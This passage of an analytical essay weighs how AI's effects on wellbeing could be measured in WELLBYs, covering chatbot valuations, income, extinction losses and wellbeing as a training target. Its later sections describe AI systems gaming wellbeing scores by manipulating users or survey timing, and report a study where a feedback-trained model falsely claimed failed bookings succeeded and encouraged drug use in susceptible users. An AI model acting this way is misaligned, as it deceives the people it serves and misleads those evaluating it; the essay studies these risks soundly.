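The conversion itself is also doubtful. In 2019, experiments on how much money people would accept to give up search engines valued them at $17,530 a year. At that year's exchange rate of about $1.28 to the pound and the unadjusted £13,000 per WELLBY, search engines would be worth a full point of life satisfaction to each user. Yet Frijters and colleagues report no growth in American happiness over a period that included the arrival of search engines. Something else might have lowered happiness by the same amount, but more likely £13,000 is the wrong price for converting these valuations into WELLBYs.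 A low estimate of income's effect implies a price of around £80,000 per WELLBY. At that price, with the same inflation adjustment, a year of chatbot access is worth 0.04 points.

A few very high answers can also distort the average, and several of the institute's respondents expected a minority of heavy users to demand extremely high payments. Someone who wanted $10,000 a month would count as gaining more than five points, which is impossible for anyone who would rate their life above 5 without a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. Their sample can't be used to estimate the average because it excludes anyone who wanted more, but it does show that hundreds of regular users would settle for much less than $450.

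The amount a person would pay or accept for something also leaves out its effect on everyone else. Frijters has proposed an "Easterlin Discount", named after the economist Richard Easterlin, to reduce the value an appraisal gives to consumption that makes others envious. A new car may please its owner partly because it is better than the neighbours' cars, and the neighbours lose some of what the owner gains. If three quarters of the benefit of chatbots came at other people's expense in this way, the 0.24 points would fall to 0.06.

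Three quarters is probably too high for chatbots themselves, since few people envy a neighbour who gets help with an email. But a user may want $450 to give up chatbots because colleagues would keep using them and get ahead. This competitive disadvantage is different from envy but affects the calculation in the same way. If everyone gave up chatbots together, nobody would fall behind, and each person might ask for much less.

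Response shift might also keep a real improvement from showing up in ladder scores, if AI raised a whole population's idea of the best possible life at once.

### Income and meaning

The economist Betsey Stevenson is more optimistic about economic growth in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks.) She disputes the idea that growth stops improving lives once a country is rich. In data from the Gallup World Poll, life satisfaction rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries, with no clear stopping point. An earlier study described in Stanford HAI's *The Link Between Artificial Intelligence Jobs and Well-Being* (2020) fits this account. In American cities where AI job postings grew faster between 2014 and 2018, the economy grew faster and residents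 reported better wellbeing, though the researchers could not show that AI was the cause.

If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, an extra $1,000 adds about ten times as much wellbeing for someone who earns $10,000 as for someone who earns $100,000. Who receives the money from AI could therefore matter more than how much there is. Stevenson warns that most workers may have to wait for it. During Britain's early industrialisation, from about 1760 to 1840, output per head grew while real wages hardly rose.

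Even widely shared growth would add little to the world's average life satisfaction. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Fourteen years at 5% would double people's incomes, while fourteen years at 2% would raise them by about 32%. With the Treasury review's estimate of 0.35 to 0.50 for income's long-run effect, the faster growth would leave people in those countries 0.14 to 0.20 points more satisfied than the slower growth would. About one person in seven lives in an advanced economy, so the world average would rise by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 points, leaving the ladder nearly flat even if one accepts Stevenson's evidence.

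A sense of meaning does not follow income in the same way. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, those in poor countries were more likely to say yes. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they accounted for religion. Within Japan, people with higher incomes report slightly more *ikigai*, or reason for living, but income is more closely linked to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community matter much more for *ikigai* than income does. Stevenson concludes that we cannot rely on higher incomes from AGI to protect people from a loss of meaning.

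In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu cautions that the pattern across countries is only a correlation. She also thinks governments could replace the income people lose with their jobs more easily than the happiness and meaning. A rough calculation supports her on happiness. Using the same estimates of income's effect, a person who lost their job but kept their full pay would need their income to rise to 2.5 to 3.7 times that pay to offset the 0.46-point drop from unemployment.

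That penalty might shrink if most people stopped working, since part of the pain of unemployment may come from being out of work when others have jobs. Stevenson cites evidence that lower-income workers find more meaning and purpose after they retire. But if AI did make people richer and their lives less meaningful, the loss of meaning would reduce a WELLBY total only to the extent that it lowered their life satisfaction.

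### Human extinction

Some AI researchers fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Surveys contribute little to a WELLBY estimate of that loss. About 8.2 billion people are alive, with an average ladder score of 5.44. If one treats ladder points as WELLBYs and puts the neutral point at 1, humanity produces 8.2 billion × 4.44, or about 36 billion WELLBYs a year. The total loss depends on how many years of this one counts. The figures below assume that the population and its average score would otherwise stay the same:

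| Whose lives count | Equivalent years at today's level | WELLBYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with 40 years left on average, undiscounted | 40 | 1.5 trillion |
| Everyone over the next million years, undiscounted | 1,000,000 | 36,000 trillion |
| Everyone for ever, discounted at 1.5% a year | 68 | 2.5 trillion |
| Everyone for ever, discounted at 0.5% a year | 201 | 7.3 trillion |

Raising the average score from 5.44 to 7 would increase each total by about a third. Counting a million years of future people makes the loss 25,000 times as large as counting only people alive now. Philosophers disagree about whether to count future people. Some think a person who never exists is not harmed, so only people who exist or will exist anyway matter. Others think it is a loss when a good life is never lived, regardless of who would have lived it.

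The usual discount rate of 1.5% is unsuitable for judging a policy to prevent extinction, because one percentage point of it is an allowance for catastrophe. Using the full rate would assume some of the risk that the policy is meant to remove. Without that point, the rate is 0.5% and the estimated loss from extinction is nearly three times as large.

Even if only people alive now count, lowering the chance of imminent extinction by one percentage point would save about 15 billion WELLBYs in expectation. That equals the gain from raising the life satisfaction of everyone alive by a tenth of a point for eighteen years.

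## Life satisfaction as a target for AI policy and AI systems

Some researchers want to make wellbeing a goal for AI as well as a measure of its effects. Governments could require AI companies to promise gains in wellbeing in return for public money. Evaluators could test whether models treat users in ways that are good for them, and developers could train models to make users' lives better. None of the main proposals uses WELLBYs, and most do not use life satisfaction.

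### A condition on public money

The EU's AI Act describes AI as "a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being" (quoted in O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy* (2026), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt, Daria Onitiu and Netta Weinstein propose making happiness a third goal of AI policy, alongside protecting rights and encouraging innovation. They argue that the public already subsidises AI through tax breaks, direct funding, privileged access to land, water and electricity, and weaker data protection and labour laws. Under their proposal, a company would have to predict a measurable gain in public happiness before receiving such help, and the government would hold it to that prediction.

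In *Rethinking EU AI policy*, a summary of the proposal, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) focus on three sources of happiness: relatedness (lasting bonds with other people and with nature), competence (acting effectively and meeting challenges) and autonomy (acting for reasons one endorses). They think AI threatens all three. Chatbots that imitate empathy can crowd out friends, students who rely on AI may lose skills, and flattery or persuasive advertising can steer people's choices. The summary does not mention the WELLBY or a life satisfaction score.

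These are sensible things to measure. *Needs and well being across Europe*, an analysis of survey data from 48,550 people in 27 countries, found that all three were strongly related to life satisfaction, even after accounting for social and economic position. This is only a correlation, and being satisfied with life may make people feel more capable and less alone.

But the three determinants provide no way to weigh a gain in one against a loss in another. If an app made its users more competent but less close to their friends, the company could accurately report the gain and its critics the loss. Asking users about their life satisfaction would show the net effect as they see it. Converting the answers into WELLBYs would also let officials compare any net gain with the subsidy. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a subsidy of £130 million would have to produce 10,000 WELLBYs to justify its cost, for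 example by raising the life satisfaction of 100,000 people by 0.1 points for a year.

A WELLBY total would have to include people who never use the product. In Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, Wachter cites reports from Ireland that demand for electricity and water already exceeds supply, which raises residents' bills. A trial among a company's users would miss that cost. Wachter also complains that the case for deregulation ignores its downsides, such as how many people would lose legal recourse when AI harms them. The total would have to include those losses too.

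The three determinants would still be worth measuring alongside life satisfaction. They could help explain why it rose or fell, and a loss of autonomy can matter even when people remain satisfied.

### Tests of models

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses 809 metrics to test how models behave towards users. Each metric describes a behaviour that is good or bad for people. For example, guiding a student towards their own solution counts as good, and doing the work for them counts as bad. The researchers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, an average of six per metric for each model. A language model then judged whether each behaviour had occurred, and human experts agreed with its judgement in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

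The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time. They differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful.

These percentages can't be converted into WELLBYs, because they describe how models behave with simulated users, and nobody's life satisfaction changes in those conversations. The models' rankings also depended on how much weight each metric received. The weights could be based on evidence of how much each behaviour changes people's life satisfaction, but collecting that evidence for 809 behaviours would take a great many trials.

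Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) describe an older standard, IEEE 7010, that measures people directly. A company can choose indicators from twelve areas of life, such as health, work and community, and track them over time among users and others whom its product affects. The standard does not combine these indicators into a single score, so it leaves the same trade-offs unresolved as Wachter's three determinants. A simple before-and-after comparison would also attribute to the product the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

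Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a single number, but for a whole economy and without asking people how their lives are going. The formula multiplies agency, wellbeing and economic stability, and it infers wellbeing from how people spend their time:

$$W=\left(\frac{h_f+\alpha h_a}{h_f}\right)^{\mu}\left(\frac{h_r+\beta h_a}{h_r}\right)^{\nu}$$

Here $h_a$ is the number of working hours that automation takes over each week, and $h_f$ and $h_r$ are the hours people previously had for family and for rest. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of the freed time that go to family and rest, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ set how much each matters. Kandasamy assumes 7 hours for family, 8 for rest, and 0.5 for both $\mu$ and $\nu$. If automation freed 20 hours and people split them equally between family and rest, $W$ would rise from 1 to $\sqrt{17/7\times 18/8}\approx 2.3$.

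More free time does not always raise life satisfaction. People who lose a full-time job gain about 40 free hours a week, yet their life satisfaction falls by 0.46 points on top of the effect of lost wages. Kandasamy accounts for employment elsewhere in the formula, but $W$ still gives unwanted free time the same value as any other free time.

### Training a model to raise life satisfaction

Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people which of two replies they prefer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this rewards models for telling users what they want to hear. Someone who keeps asking about a date's ambiguous signals may get a comforting answer every time. No single answer is wrong, but after several weeks they may still not have faced the truth.

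Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode that is trained for long-term wellbeing and that users could overrule or switch off. Surveys days or weeks later would first help evaluate the mode, and could later help train it if researchers had validated them. The surveys could include the Satisfaction with Life Scale, an established questionnaire, and outcomes specific to the user's problem, but the proposal does not use WELLBYs.

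Life satisfaction is a hard signal to train on because it is slow and noisy. A user might read a thousand replies between two surveys. If their score rises from 6 to 7, the developer cannot tell which replies helped, or whether the cause was something else, such as a pay rise. Machine learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

Even comparing two versions of a model takes a large trial. The number of people needed in each arm is

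$$n=\frac{2(z_{\text{sig}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2^2}{0.1^2}\approx 6{,}300$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of life satisfaction, taken as 2 points, and $\delta$ is the effect the trial should be able to detect, here 0.1 points. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The whole trial therefore needs about 12,600 people. Detecting an effect of 0.04 points, the lower estimate of what a year of chatbot access is worth, would take about 39,000 people in each arm. Adjusting for people's scores before the trial would reduce these numbers by about a third if the earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.6.

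Large AI companies have enough users for such trials. But each trial would produce one result about one version of a model, while training needs feedback on many individual replies.

The same noise limits how strictly a government could hold a company to a promised gain. If a company promised a gain of 0.1 points and a trial with 6,300 people in each arm found that gain, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.03 to 0.17, so the true gain might be less than a third of what the company promised. Narrowing the margin to 0.02 points either way would take about 77,000 people in each arm.

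Anderson and colleagues suggest signals that are easier to collect. A developer could score individual replies for behaviours that psychologists link to wellbeing, or train another model to predict outcomes from part of a conversation. Researchers would still have to check these signals against what later happened to people.

No one seems to have trained a language model on real people's reported life satisfaction, and published experiments use measures that are faster to collect. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to comfort simulated users and rewarded it based on the user's emotion score at the end of the conversation. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, but the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, and the study did not measure any real person's wellbeing. *Reinforcement Learning from User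 Feedback* (2025) describes a reward based on real people's feedback, but the reward is a prediction of whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction. That reaction shows whether people liked the reply, which may have little to do with how satisfied they are with their lives.

Studies of mental health apps use measures closer to life satisfaction, although they use them to evaluate the apps rather than train them. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of the chatbot Ash. Users reported their life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and activity at the start and after four weeks. Those who used Ash on more days or for longer were doing better at week four, after adjusting for their starting scores. But each measure of use explained only about 0.6% to 2.2% of the remaining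 variation. The study also had no control group, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using an app.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports stronger evidence from a six-week randomised trial of an app called Flourish. The app increased students' calm, positive feelings. The researchers suspect that it also strengthened students' sense of belonging by encouraging actions such as expressing gratitude. These outcomes are not life satisfaction, so the trial does not directly estimate WELLBYs.

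### How a system could raise the score

Suppose a developer overcame these problems and rewarded a system for its users' average life satisfaction. One can write that average as

$$\overline{LS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in R}(w_i+s_i+e_i)$$

where $R$ is the group of $n$ users who answer the survey, $w_i$ is how well person $i$'s life is going, $s_i$ is how generously they judge it, and $e_i$ is anything that sways their answer on the day. A change in any of these could raise the average, but the developer wants only an increase in $w_i$.

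The system might improve lives, for example by helping an unemployed user find work. It might also lower people's standards, a form of response shift, by telling users who complain about their marriages that most marriages are worse. That could relieve some people and keep others in bad marriages. It might also influence answers by sending the survey just after good news, or by being so friendly that a low score feels rude.

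Changing who answers the survey would also raise the average. If 80 users score 7 and 20 score 3, the average is 6.2. If the 20 unhappiest users leave, the average rises to 7 although nobody's life has improved. Fewer than a third of the people in Anthropic's user study answered its second survey, so this kind of distortion could be large.

An outside organisation could prevent some of this by choosing the participants in advance, sending the survey on unpredictable dates and following up people who had stopped using the product. Lowered standards would be harder to detect, because people would be answering honestly.

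All of these are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse when officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording.

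A wellbeing score $M$ can be written as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is true wellbeing and $\xi$ is the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pushing $M$ ever higher depends on how common extreme errors are. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains, optimisation remains useful if extreme values of $G$ are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

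Life satisfaction could easily be a bad target for AI systems. Few replies can improve someone's life by a full point, but a well-timed survey or gentle pressure might raise their answer that much. If a developer tries millions of replies and keeps those followed by the highest scores, many of those replies may have raised the score without improving the person's life. That could happen even if life satisfaction is a good measure in ordinary surveys, where nobody is trying to raise it.

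*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with thumbs-up ratings. The researchers trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users, and it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Identifying them was fairly easy in this experiment because users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible. But the manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

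*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), whose lead author works at OpenAI, calls the use of flattery and similar social cues to win higher ratings "social reward hacking" and warns that it could undermine users' longer-term wellbeing. A life satisfaction survey several weeks later would penalise some of this behaviour, because by then a traveller, for example, would know that their booking didn't exist.

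Kandasamy's formula also proved easy to game. In a simulation based on the US economy, learning programs rewarded only for raising the Human Utility Factor increased automation to between 30 and 40 hours a week. The wellbeing component at least doubled and the overall score reached 1.4 to 1.7, but wages fell below the model's living wage. Kandasamy concludes that regulators should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score.

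### Compared with the targets already in use

Engagement and GDP are proxies too, and companies and governments already pursue them. Anderson and colleagues point out that if developers avoid measuring wellbeing because it is difficult, they will keep training models for engagement and retention, whose long-run effects nobody audits.

Joel Lehman, an AI researcher, and Amanda Ngo, a coach, argue in *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* (The Gradient, 2024) that people are guided by what they measure, so a better measure is worth having even if it is still flawed. They would use many measures, revise them as problems appear, and avoid optimising directly for any of them. A measure that left out autonomy, for instance, could encourage a paternalistic AI that made people happy by taking decisions away from them.

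Lehman and Ngo distinguish between what a model can do, how it behaves, how people use it and how it affects their lives. ImpactBench measures behaviour, while life satisfaction measures effects on lives. A developer could train a model on behaviours that seem likely to help people, then check in a separate trial whether life satisfaction rose, without ever rewarding the model for the survey score. Lehman and Ngo also want to train models on short-term proxies for long-term wellbeing, such as the quality of close relationships. This is hard to reconcile with their warning about direct targets.

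Wellbeing needs to be measured separately because achieving a worthwhile aim may not improve people's lives overall. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 social media users either to keep their usual feeds or to have them altered for up to six months. It tested five ways of promoting posts that might bridge political divides or inform people. People spent slightly more time on X but less on Facebook and Reddit. Political polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, but the researchers found no effect on wellbeing.

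O'Neill and colleagues recommend satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once rather than maximising any single measure. For a chatbot, this might mean setting minimum levels for users' life satisfaction, autonomy and time with friends. Once a score reached its minimum, training would no longer reward the system for manipulating it, though the incentive would remain below that level. The drawback is that a life satisfaction minimum of 6 gives no credit for raising someone from 7 to 8, which a WELLBY total counts the same as raising someone from 3 to 4.
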